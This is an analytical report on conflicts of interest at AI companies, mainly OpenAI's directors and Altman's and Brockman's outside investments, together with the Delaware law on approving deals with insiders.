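| Director | Outside position | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs Sierra | Customer, and increasingly a competitor |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, which owns Poe | Customer and competitor |
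| David Vélez | Runs the digital bank Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY | Customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Led Global Infrastructure Partners when he joined | Investor in data centres and energy |
| Zico Kolter | Professor; co-founded Gray Swan AI | Supplier of safety tests |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at a federal AI testing centre | Public office |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Former public office |
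| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | On the drug company Pfizer's board when she joined | Possible customer |
| Nicole Seligman | On three companies' boards when she joined, including Paramount's | Possible customers |

Vélez and Vince joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in July 2026. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation praised their experience running global institutions but did not mention that their banks were OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both banks are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which is a good reason to appoint people who have run listed banks.

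A business customer can have a lot of money at stake without its relationship with the developer being improper. Nubank has more than 135 million customers, so a price cut of ten cents per customer each year would save it more than $13.5 million annually. Vélez could easily sit out a vote on Nubank's contract. A price cut for all business customers would be harder to handle, because it would help Nubank along with thousands of other firms.

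The asset manager BlackRock bought Ogunlesi's firm in 2024, a few months before he joined OpenAI's board. The firm set up a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, to finance AI infrastructure. Nvidia and Musk's xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, joined later. In October 2025 the partnership, MGX and Ogunlesi's firm agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Ogunlesi would have a direct conflict if OpenAI considered leasing space from a company these investors own. He also has a less direct interest in AI developers wanting more computing power, although one delayed model would hardly change the value of such a large portfolio.

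Kolter teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the SSC. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for weaknesses and whose platform OpenAI used to test its o3-mini model in early 2025. His interest in Gray Swan favours more testing, but it still creates a conflict, because the SSC can require safety measures and a company that sells them gains if it does. Revenue from OpenAI could also make a supplier reluctant to anger OpenAI's management. Kolter should have no part in choosing who tests OpenAI's models, and someone else should judge any results that Gray Swan provides.

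Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in autumn 2026, has a conflict of duty because he is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the US government. The Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that he would recuse himself at the Center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Federal criminal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they help direct.

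His recusal extends beyond matters involving OpenAI. It needs to, because an evaluation of a rival's model could also help OpenAI. But the government loses an expert's help with some of its most important AI work. The recusal also doesn't address anything he has already learned about other developers' models. The footnote covers his work for the government and does not say how he will handle that knowledge at OpenAI.

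### Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet

Large listed companies have had similar problems, particularly with venture capitalists on their boards. Meyer described three examples in December 2023:

- Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board while Inflection's assistant, Pi, competed with Microsoft's Copilot. He was also on the board of Tome, a start-up whose presentation software competed with PowerPoint.
- Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board while his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, held investments in OpenAI, Mistral AI and Character AI, all competitors of Meta.
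- John Doerr sat on the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, and chaired Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Together AI, which competed with Google Cloud. He had stepped back from new investments years before.

Section 8's exceptions probably protected Hoffman's position at Microsoft. Microsoft's revenue was about $212 billion in its 2023 financial year, so the ban would have applied only if its sales in competition with Inflection had reached about $4.2 billion. Section 8 normally doesn't cover an investment by a director's firm if there is no shared director or officer.

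Shareholders may not hear about such conflicts. Federal rules require listed companies to report large transactions with directors' businesses, so Meta told its shareholders about its purchase of a fitness company in which Andreessen's firm had invested. Meyer found that the rules don't require a report when a director's business only competes with the company. But a competitor may later become a party to a deal. Hoffman had interests on both sides when, in March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's two other co-founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models.

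Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, told Meyer that recusal was unlikely to solve these conflicts because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". She thought each director should choose one company and give up the other seat. Charles Elson, founding director of a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, agreed that directors can't compete with a company on whose board they sit. A Microsoft director who left the room whenever AI came up would miss much of the company's most important business, but one who stayed would learn things useful to a competitor.

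David Berger, a lawyer who advises Silicon Valley companies, defended appointing directors who run competing or customer businesses. Companies often invite these people onto their boards because they know what is happening across the industry. Californians also tend to think everyone benefits when knowledge moves between firms, which is partly why the state refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Berger acknowledged that close connections between companies could encourage monopolies and financial bubbles.

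OpenAI's experience gives his argument some support. After the November 2023 crisis, board adviser Greg Lau told MacLellan in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023) that the company needed directors who really understood AI. Research on other industries also suggests that outsiders do worse at companies that are hard to understand. The supply of experts is also limited. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *OpenAI Board's Search for New Directors Includes a Rival* that OpenAI had looked to a competitor for candidates.

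This shows that a board needs some members who know the industry, but they don't have to be running a competing business. Professors, retired executives and former officials can know a great deal about AI, though they may need to sell shares before joining. A board can also invite a competitor's founder to advise on one subject without giving him access to everything else. Minow is therefore right about direct competitors, but she goes too far if she also excludes customers for the same reason. A bank that buys AI services is affected by only some of a developer's decisions, and the board can identify many of them in advance.

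### When to disclose, recuse or resign

The right remedy depends on how much of the board's work the conflict affects and whether the director's other organisation could benefit from what she learns, even if she never votes.

- **Disclosure** is enough if her firm buys on the same terms as many others and no likely decision would affect it much more than them.
- **Recusal** fits if the conflict is serious but limited to a few decisions that the board can recognise beforehand, such as her firm's contract or a bid to buy it. She should miss the discussion and the papers as well as the vote.
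- **Resignation** from one of the two posts is necessary if the conflict affects the developer's main strategy, if ordinary board papers would help a competitor, or if recusal would keep her from the work she was appointed to do.

A director with a conflict of interest can sit out the affected decisions, but this works less well the more of them she must miss. Suppose a board makes 40 important decisions a year. If a director runs a bank that is a customer of the developer and must miss two of them, she can still do her job. If she runs a rival chatbot company and must miss 25, the board loses most of the benefit of having her, and she may still learn secrets during the other 15. No exact number separates the two cases, and the importance of the missed decisions also matters, since one decision to halt a dangerous model could matter more than the other 39 combined.

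By this test, D'Angelo needed only to disclose his job in 2018 and to recuse himself from some decisions once Quora became a large customer. He should have left one of his posts by February 2023, when OpenAI began selling a subscription that competed with Poe's. But Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left the board in the first seven months of that year, and OpenAI did not replace them before November. If D'Angelo had also left the board, only two outsiders would have remained to oversee Altman. A board that enforces its conflict rules therefore needs replacements ready, or enforcing them will strengthen the executives it is supposed to oversee.

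Taylor's promise to recuse himself was adequate when he made it, but the board should reconsider it whenever OpenAI enters another part of Sierra's market. Vélez and Vince can probably stay on the board if they take no part in decisions about their banks' contracts. Directors without outside ties should review these conflicts at least once a year and whenever the developer launches a major product. The chief executive can supply facts about the overlap but should not decide who leaves, because he would be choosing his own overseers.

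## Executives who invest in their company's suppliers and partners

Directors mostly vote on deals that executives bring to them. A chief executive chooses which suppliers to approach, often negotiates with them, and tells the board which offer he prefers. If he owns part of a supplier, he can shape a deal before the board votes on it. The conflict is greatest when he has little or no stake in the company he runs.

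Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer owns no shares in the developer but owns 20% of a firm that makes cooling equipment. The developer signs a contract that raises the equipment firm's value by $1 billion, so she gains $200 million. A rival would have supplied the same equipment for $300 million less, and the developer's shareholders bear that whole loss. If she then spends a year on work that adds $50 billion to the developer's value, her own wealth doesn't change.

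Owning shares in the developer would do little to offset her incentive to overpay. If she owned 1% of it, the overpayment would cost her $3 million, compared with her $200 million gain. Each extra dollar in the price moves from the developer to the supplier, so as a rough rule, an executive profits from overpaying whenever she owns a larger share of the supplier than of the developer.

The contract may still be a good one, since her firm's equipment might be the best available. She may also want the developer to succeed for reasons other than money, and a supplier with one big customer does badly if that customer fails.

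### Altman's holdings

Sam Altman built his investment portfolio while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and kept adding to it at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (2024) put the holdings he controlled at $2.8 billion or more, in over 400 companies by his own estimate. *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* (Jin and Clark, 2026) reports that he has pledged start-up shares as security for a credit line from the bank JPMorgan Chase. If those start-ups rose in value, he could borrow and invest more without selling any shares. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024, and his only stake in the company is a small indirect one through Y Combinator.

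The best figures on Altman's investments come from a document that Elon Musk's lawyers showed in May 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. It listed Altman's interests in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest at the end of 2025 were in the fusion company Helion, the payments company Stripe ($633 million) and the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences.

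The table uses those court values where they exist. Its entries for the Helion investment request, Stoke Space and Merge Labs come from the Journal's reporting, as retold in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026).

| Company | Altman's stake | OpenAI's dealing | His stated or reported role | Who approved it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
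| Helion (fusion power) | About a third, worth $1.65 billion | Power agreements in 2024 and 2026; a request to invest about $500 million | Suggested both the partnership and the investment; says he recused himself from the decisions | Others at OpenAI, whom it has not named | OpenAI refused to invest but can buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035 |
| Reddit (social media) | Over $600 million at its 2024 listing; sold by the end of 2025 | Content deal, May 2024 | Took part in the talks | OpenAI's board | Deal signed |
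| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | Unclear | Unclear | Deal signed; Cerebras listed in May 2026 |
| Retro Biosciences | $258 million | Research partnership | Not directly involved, according to OpenAI | Unclear | Joint work on a model for designing proteins |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | Held through his family office; value unknown | Talks about a purchase or a controlling stake | Approached Stoke | No deal reached a decision | Talks inactive by April 2026 |
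| Merge Labs (brain implants and sensors) | None, but he helped found it and sits on its board | Investment and joint research, January 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI became an investor |

"Unclear" means only that public accounts don't settle the point. OpenAI may have handled those deals properly.

### Helion

Altman became chairman of the fusion company Helion in 2015 and invested $375 million in it in 2021, according to GeekWire. A contract with a famous customer is unusually valuable to Helion because it has no revenue and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially.

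Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the agreement. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

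That recusal was narrow because the chief executive could still propose the deal and recommend it. Everyone who then worked on it knew what he wanted and that he would still be their boss afterwards. Independent approval at the end can stop a bad deal, but it has little effect on which deals reach that stage or how hard staff look for alternatives.

Jin and Clark reported that Altman later asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, after the company had fallen behind on its promises and begun to run short of cash. According to Business Today, OpenAI would have put in about $500 million of an expected $1 billion, at a valuation of around $35 billion. Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion, so Altman's stake would have risen on paper from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion, before dilution from the new shares.

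OpenAI refused Altman's proposal to invest $500 million in Helion, which would have bought it about 1.4% of the company. In June 2026 the venture firm Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, led a $465 million round that valued Helion at $15.5 billion, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*. At that valuation, the same stake would have been worth about $220 million. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's backing might have persuaded others to pay more, and either price could prove far too high or too low.

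The refusal is good evidence that Altman does not simply get what he wants. But some employees avoided an internal Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages could end up in court. People who doubted the technology may have kept quiet as a result, and whoever made the decision needed to hear their doubts.

OpenAI signed another agreement, which gives it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. That is a thousand times the 50 megawatts that Helion's first plant is supposed to supply to Microsoft under a deal Latitude Media described in 2023. OpenAI's agreement is probably the one from March 2026 that Altman told the court he knew of but wasn't familiar with in detail. When he testified, OpenAI had not bought or received any power from Helion.

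A right to buy power may be sensible for OpenAI, which needs so much of it, and may cost almost nothing if the plants never work. Helion benefits much sooner. It has cited the contract in talks with possible investors, Business Today reported, and its funding round had grown to $500 million by September 2026 (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*), despite doubts about its schedule for Microsoft. If OpenAI reviews deals mainly by how much it will pay, it could treat an agreement like this as minor even when the agreement is worth a great deal to Altman.

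Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, as Helion and OpenAI explored a larger partnership. This ended his conflict of duty, since he no longer has to seek the best price for Helion, but he kept his stake and so still has a conflict of interest. He testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and computing power. Recusing himself from contracts with Helion would not cover a decision to turn down a rival power company, although Helion could gain from that too.

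While the Japanese investment group SoftBank was negotiating to put $40 billion into OpenAI, Altman asked it to back Helion as well, and it did. Such a request would be hard to catch with any policy on OpenAI's contracts, because OpenAI was not a party to the Helion deal. But SoftBank had reason to please Altman and might have expected something in return from OpenAI. There is no evidence that it received better terms. To manage this risk, OpenAI would need to know when its chief executive asks its investors and suppliers for favours unrelated to OpenAI.

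### Two accounts of the Reddit deal

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman owned Reddit shares. OpenAI said its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it.

Altman gave a fuller account in court two years later. He said the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said other people from OpenAI were in the room and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Molo said Altman had spearheaded the negotiations and had an "obvious conflict".

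The two accounts could both be true. The chief operating officer could have led the work while Altman joined some of the talks, and in both accounts the board approved the result. But the 2024 statement gave readers no reason to think that Altman had negotiated at all. A company that discloses a conflict to reassure people should also mention it if the conflicted person took part in the negotiations.

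Altman also used the word "recusal" loosely, since he withdrew from the final approval but not from the discussion or the negotiation. His private interest favoured Reddit, because he owned no shares in OpenAI directly and his Reddit holdings had been worth more than $600 million on the day it listed in March. Reddit's shares rose 13% on news of the deal, according to Quartz. If his stake was still worth $600 million, he gained about $78 million on paper from a deal that Molo valued at $200 million. The shares might have risen as much if someone else had negotiated, and Altman may have bargained hard for OpenAI.

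The board had a reason to want him in the talks, because he had been a Reddit director until 2022 and OpenAI faced a possible lawsuit. But it could have gotten most of the benefit by asking him to brief OpenAI's negotiators and then leave the talks to them.

OpenAI later handled a similar case better. In October 2025 it bought Software Applications, a small company on the court's list, and disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had held a passive investment in the company. It named the two executives who led the purchase and said independent board committees had approved it.

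### Small stakes, family stakes and board seats

Altman's Cerebras stake is much less worrying than the size of OpenAI's contract suggests. The computing deal is worth $10 billion, but his holding was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, about a five-hundredth of his Helion stake. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile retelling of a Journal investigation, reports that the stake rose more than sixfold in the following six months. That would make it worth about $20 million, which would hardly change Altman's fortune. OpenAI gained too, and a headline in The Information counted it among the winners from Cerebras's listing. For a stake of this size, disclosing it and having someone else make the decision should normally be enough.

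Retro Biosciences is closer to the hypothetical at the start of this section. Altman's $258 million stake is large, and a partnership with OpenAI could help the company attract investors even if OpenAI pays it nothing. OpenAI said in 2025 that Altman was not directly involved in the work and that his investments did not influence its decisions. That statement deserves some weight, but researchers who know their chief executive has funded a company could favor it without being told to.

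Altman reportedly suggested that OpenAI buy Stoke Space or take a controlling stake in it. A buyer usually pays more than the current price for control, and existing shareholders receive the difference. Jin and Clark describe Altman as a Stoke shareholder through Hydrazine, his family office, while Business Today reports that his husband invested through it. A sensible conflict policy would count a spouse's holdings, so it shouldn't matter which account is right.

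Altman has no equity in Merge Labs, so a rule that covered only financial interests would not cover his role there. But he sits on Merge's board while running OpenAI, which has invested in Merge and works with it. If Merge wants cheaper access to OpenAI's models, he owes loyalty to both companies. He also helped found Merge, and founders often care about a company even if they own none of it.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund and the directors who dismissed Altman

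OpenAI set up the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside investors. It presented the fund as its own, but Altman legally owned and controlled it. According to Quartz, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in 2024 that he had kept his ownership from the board while repeatedly presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. As an OpenAI employee, he would not have been independent even without the fund.

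OpenAI said in early 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name as a temporary measure to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. That March, it transferred control from Altman to another of the fund's managers.

The board would still have needed to know who controlled the fund, because that person could decide which start-ups received OpenAI's endorsement, and some of them might be companies he already owned part of or wanted to invest in. No public evidence shows that Altman used the fund that way.

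Toner accused Altman more broadly of dishonesty, including withholding information from the board for years, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She and Tasha McCauley testified in 2026 that he had lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was not trying to deceive the board, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

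Jin and Clark wrote that some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt they could not tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals, because he had not disclosed enough about his start-up investments. Directors can't ask a chief executive to step aside from a deal if they don't know he owns part of the other company. The complaint is more convincing about Altman's hundreds of smaller holdings than about Helion, because his role at Helion was public and, by his own account, he had raised the company with the board in 2022.

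WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal might have established what he disclosed and when, but OpenAI's published summary doesn't mention his investments or the fund.

### Greg Brockman's other investments

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also has stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman confirms IPO exploration and $30B personal stake* (2026) reports that at the trial he disclosed $471 million in Stripe, where he used to work, and a stake in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI. He is also an investor in Helion.

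His incentives differ from Altman's because he owns so much of OpenAI. His stake of about $30 billion is roughly 3.5% of the company at a valuation of $850 billion. If OpenAI overpaid Stripe by $100 million, he would lose about $3.5 million as an OpenAI shareholder and gain only about $700,000 as a Stripe shareholder, since his share of Stripe would be about 0.7% at its 2024 valuation of $65 billion. Overpaying a supplier would make him richer only if he owned more than 3.5% of it or if the contract raised its value by far more than OpenAI paid. The available reports don't give the size of his CoreWeave stake.

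Brockman's tie to Altman may matter more than his ties to any of these companies. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of the Altman family fund, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*. Musk's lawyers suggested that this gave Brockman a financial reason to side with Altman. The fund probably explains little about Brockman's loyalty, because his far larger stake in OpenAI gave him his own reasons to side with Altman.

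As president, Brockman is an obvious person to take over a negotiation when Altman, the chief executive, steps aside. But Brockman also has an interest in Helion, and possibly in other companies through the family fund. If Altman recuses himself from a Helion deal, Brockman should do the same. The decision then has to go to the board or to someone who reports to both men.

### The March 2024 policy and OpenAI's defence

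In March 2024, when OpenAI announced the results of WilmerHale's review, it also said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The board assigned its audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and executives. OpenAI has not published the policy, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers relatives' holdings, whether it stops executives from proposing deals with their own companies, or how large a stake must be for the policy to apply.

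OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended the arrangements that year, telling the Journal that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments" and that a "fully independent audit committee" reviewed all potential conflicts. Taylor was in a better position to know than outside critics, because directors see disclosures that journalists don't. He had also joined a board whose first task was to repair the damage from Altman's dismissal.

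Some later events support Altman. OpenAI turned down the Helion investment even though he wanted it, and the Stoke talks ended without a deal. He sold his Reddit shares and left Helion's board. He also began investing in Helion around the time he helped found OpenAI, years before OpenAI needed power on this scale, so he can't have bought the stake to exploit OpenAI's contracts. He had invested in more than 400 start-ups, so some ties to the companies a fast-growing AI developer deals with are to be expected. Mark Molumphy, a corporate governance lawyer, told Latitude Media in 2023 that such overlaps were "a very big problem in Silicon Valley", not one specific to Altman.

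Taylor's statement is nevertheless hard to test, because nobody outside OpenAI can read the policy he says was followed. He also made it two years before the Journal reported the Helion funding request, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI handled that request. The number of overlaps has also grown. According to 新智元's account of the Journal's June 2026 investigation, at least ten companies in which Altman had invested had struck deals with OpenAI or were in talks with it.

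### The trial and the House inquiry

Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at a charity's expense, and he cited Altman's outside stakes as part of that case. He asked the court for $150 billion in damages and for the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. On 18 May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed his claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

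Because the case was decided on timing, neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether any of Altman's deals breached his duties. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether he engaged in self-dealing. Musk owns a competitor, which is a reason to be careful with his lawyers' descriptions of events, but the list of holdings and Altman's sworn answers are useful whatever Musk's motives were.

Ten days before the verdict, James Comer, chairman of the US House of Representatives' oversight committee, had written to Altman. His committee was investigating whether insiders were using charities' money to inflate the value of companies in which they had a stake. Comer asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, a briefing from the executive responsible for the audit committee's work on conflicts, all its past and present conflict-of-interest policies, and every document about the audit committee since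 2015 (House Oversight Committee, 2026).

Neither side appears to have published a reply, so the policy may have reached Congress without becoming public. Comer's concerns about Helion came from press reports, and his letter contains no new evidence. Separately, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, to examine OpenAI's documents before its planned listing. The SEC declined to comment.

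### Open questions and possible remedies

No court, regulator or published investigation has found that Altman or Brockman breached a duty through an outside investment. Owning part of a supplier is not a breach, and neither is suggesting a deal with it, provided the people who decide know about the stake and are free to refuse. Three questions about Altman's conduct remain open, and OpenAI probably holds the documents that would answer them:

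- Did the directors know enough about his holdings and the Startup Fund before November 2023? His disclosure forms and the board's minutes should show this.
- Did the 2024 policy allow him to propose the Helion investment? Its text would probably settle the matter.
- Did his presence affect what OpenAI paid Reddit? Records of the mediation could show who made each offer, and what the chief operating officer had been prepared to pay.

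Companies usually deal with such conflicts before an executive takes the job. Jin and Clark explain that boards of listed companies typically bar their top executives from holding large outside stakes and pay them in the company's own shares. OpenAI did neither with Altman, and giving him shares now would solve only part of the problem. If he received the 7% stake that OpenAI's board was reported to be considering in 2024, most of his wealth would depend on OpenAI, which would give him a strong financial reason to want it to do well. But for every extra dollar OpenAI paid Helion, he would lose 7 cents on his OpenAI stake and gain about 33 cents on his Helion stake.

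Selling the outside stake removes the conflict completely, as it did with Reddit, whose shares are publicly traded. Altman's one-third stake in Helion, a private fusion company, would be much harder to sell, and buyers might wonder why its most prominent backer wanted to leave. A blind trust, in which a manager runs someone's investments without telling them what it holds, would not help because Altman would know that the trust probably still owned the Helion stake.

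The remaining option is a broader recusal. Altman would not propose or negotiate deals with companies in which he has a large stake, recommend those companies to staff, or take part in OpenAI's choice between them and their rivals. Directors with no stake in the companies would decide, with advice from staff whose pay and promotion he did not control. This would be excessive for Cerebras. For Helion, it would exclude OpenAI's chief executive from some of OpenAI's most important energy decisions. If the board thinks it needs him for those decisions, it has a strong reason to insist that he sell his stake.

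## Approving and disclosing deals with insiders

A company that wants to buy from a firm its chief executive partly owns usually follows the same six steps, whatever it is buying:

1. **Disclosure.** The insider tells the board what he owns, what he could gain, and what part he has already played in the deal.
2. **Recusal.** He withdraws from some or all of the work on it.
3. **Review.** Directors with no stake take over, ideally as a committee with its own lawyers and the power to refuse.
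4. **Valuation.** An outside expert compares the price with what others charge.
5. **Approval.** The disinterested directors vote, and the minutes record their reasons.
6. **Reporting.** The company tells its shareholders, its auditor or the public.

Suppose an AI developer needs backup batteries for its data centres. Its chief executive owns 2% of the developer and 30% of a battery maker, which offers to supply the batteries for $500 million. Other makers would charge about $460 million. If the developer accepts the offer, it pays an extra $40 million, of which the chief executive gains $12 million through his stake in the battery maker and loses $800,000 through his stake in the developer.

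An expert is more useful to the committee before the two sides agree on a price, because the committee can use the expert's figure to bargain. If they have already agreed on $500 million, the expert will probably report a range, and the deal will pass if that range is, say, $430 million to $510 million. The committee also needs the freedom to approach other battery makers, because otherwise it can only accept the insider's offer or go without batteries.

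### Degrees of recusal

"Recusal" can mean anything from sitting out a vote to knowing nothing about the deal. Each row in the table adds to the one above it.

| The insider gives up | He can still | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Argue for the deal, negotiate it and read everything | His colleagues decide in front of him, after hearing his case |
| The discussion | Negotiate with the supplier and brief the staff | The directors can speak freely, but about terms he shaped |
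| The negotiation | Read the rival bids and the board's papers | His other company could learn what it has to beat |
| The information | Run the rest of the company | The staff still know what he wants |

Access to information can be as valuable to an insider as a vote. Suppose the battery maker could profitably supply the batteries for $440 million. If its part-owner has seen a rival's bid of $460 million, it can offer $459 million and win. The developer then pays $19 million more than it needed to, even though the part-owner neither voted on the deal nor negotiated it.

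Even the widest recusal doesn't stop employees from guessing what the chief executive wants. A purchasing manager who prefers another battery maker may still choose the one he has invested in, without being told to, because he sets her bonus. The board can have her report to the committee's chair on this purchase, have someone else set her pay for the year, and collect rival bids before staff learn of his interest. Collecting bids early won't work if the whole company already knows about his investment, as at OpenAI with Altman's stake in Helion.

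A wide recusal can also deprive the committee of expertise, since the chief executive may know more about batteries than anyone else at the company. The committee can question him at the start, record his answers, and then continue without him. When a company announces that someone "recused himself", it should specify which parts of the process he stayed out of.

### Business judgement and entire fairness

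If a shareholder sues over the batteries, a Delaware judge first has to decide how closely to examine the deal. Under the business judgement rule, the court presumes that the directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the company's interest, and doesn't ask whether it would have paid the same price. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the deal had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

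The court then applies a much harder test, called entire fairness, under which the defendants normally have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The judge looks at who proposed the deal and when, who negotiated it, what the directors knew, how they approved it, and what the company got for its money. These suits often go to trial or settle, whereas suits under the business judgement rule often end before the shareholder sees any internal documents.

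Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar company SolarCity, for about $2.6 billion in shares, shows how the test works. Elon Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder, and he owned about 22% of Tesla. Tesla's board did not form a special committee, and Musk repeatedly pressed for the deal and talked to the bankers advising Tesla. The judge, Joseph Slights, assumed that Musk controlled Tesla and required him to prove that the deal was entirely fair. In 2022 he criticised Musk's involvement but ruled in his favour, finding that Tesla had paid a fair price. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023. A deal can therefore pass the test despite a poor process if the price is fair, but Musk had to go through an 11-day trial and years of litigation to prove it, which an independent committee might have prevented.

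### Section 144 since 2025

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law covers deals in which a director, officer or controlling owner has an interest. Before March 2025, it did little more than stop such a deal from being void merely because of that interest. Under the amended law, a company that follows one of the approved routes (safe harbours) can also block damages and court orders based on the conflict, as Open Casebook explains. Tesla had already left Delaware by then, and Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many people saw the amendment as an effort to keep companies that were thinking of leaving because of recent court decisions.

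The table summarises the routes in the amended text, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

| Who has the interest | Any one of these protects the deal |
|---|---|
| A director or officer | Informed approval by a majority of the disinterested directors; an informed vote of the disinterested shareholders; proof that the deal was fair |
| A controlling owner | Approval by a committee with power to negotiate and refuse; a vote of the disinterested shareholders on which the deal depends; proof that it was fair |
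| A controlling owner who is buying out the other shareholders | The committee and the vote together; proof that it was fair |

Of the developer's nine directors, one is the chief executive, two work for him, and the other six are disinterested. At least four of those six must approve the battery contract, in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing about the chief executive's 30% stake and any part he played in starting or negotiating the deal. If they do, a shareholder can't recover the extra $40 million from him or the other directors on the ground that he had a conflict of interest.

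Section 144 doesn't require the chief executive to recuse himself. It protects the contract even if he proposed it, negotiated it, attended the meeting and voted, as long as the other directors knew about his interest and his role in the deal. The law also doesn't require an outside valuation, although directors who never checked another maker's price would find it harder to deny gross negligence. If he hid that he had invited the battery maker to bid, the board's approval might not count, and the defendants would then have to rely on a shareholder vote or prove that the deal was fair.

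If five of the nine directors had a conflict, the board would have to send the contract to a committee of at least two directors it had found to be disinterested.

If the chief executive also holds 60% of the developer's votes, an ordinary board vote no longer protects the contract. The board must either give a committee of at least two disinterested directors the power to negotiate and refuse the contract, or make the contract depend on a vote of the other shareholders. Only the votes cast count in that shareholder vote. If the company has 100 million votes, the other shareholders hold 40 million. If they cast 25 million of those, just over 12.5 million are enough to approve the contract.

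Until 2025 a controlling owner needed both the committee's approval and the shareholder vote to get the benefit of the business judgement rule. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about the dating company Match Group, that this applied to every deal that gave a controlling owner a special benefit. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) cites that decision as one source of the uncertainty the legislature wanted to end. Requiring only one of these approvals helps the owner considerably, because he can choose whichever he expects to win. A committee may be easier to persuade than pension funds, and he can vote its members off the board at the next election.

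The act also narrowed the definition of a controlling owner. A person must hold a majority of the votes, have the right to choose a majority of the board, or have at least a third of the votes together with managerial power that amounts to control. Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla when its board approved his pay plan in 2018. McCormick found that he had controlled the company for that deal, and she cancelled the plan. Under the new definition he could not have been a controlling owner, and approval by Tesla's disinterested directors could have been enough.

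Under this definition, Anthropic appears to have two controlling owners, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors and the founders' company casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If Anthropic bought batteries from a firm belonging to one founder, a court would have to decide whether one member of the founders' company counts as part of that controlling owner. If so, the purchase would need approval from the committee or the shareholders. Otherwise, the board could approve it under the easier rule for directors and officers.

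### The presumption for listed companies

All these routes depend on who is disinterested, and listed companies have another advantage in showing this. If the board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, Delaware law presumes that she is also disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. A shareholder can rebut this only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that she has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. It isn't enough that the interested person nominated or elected her.

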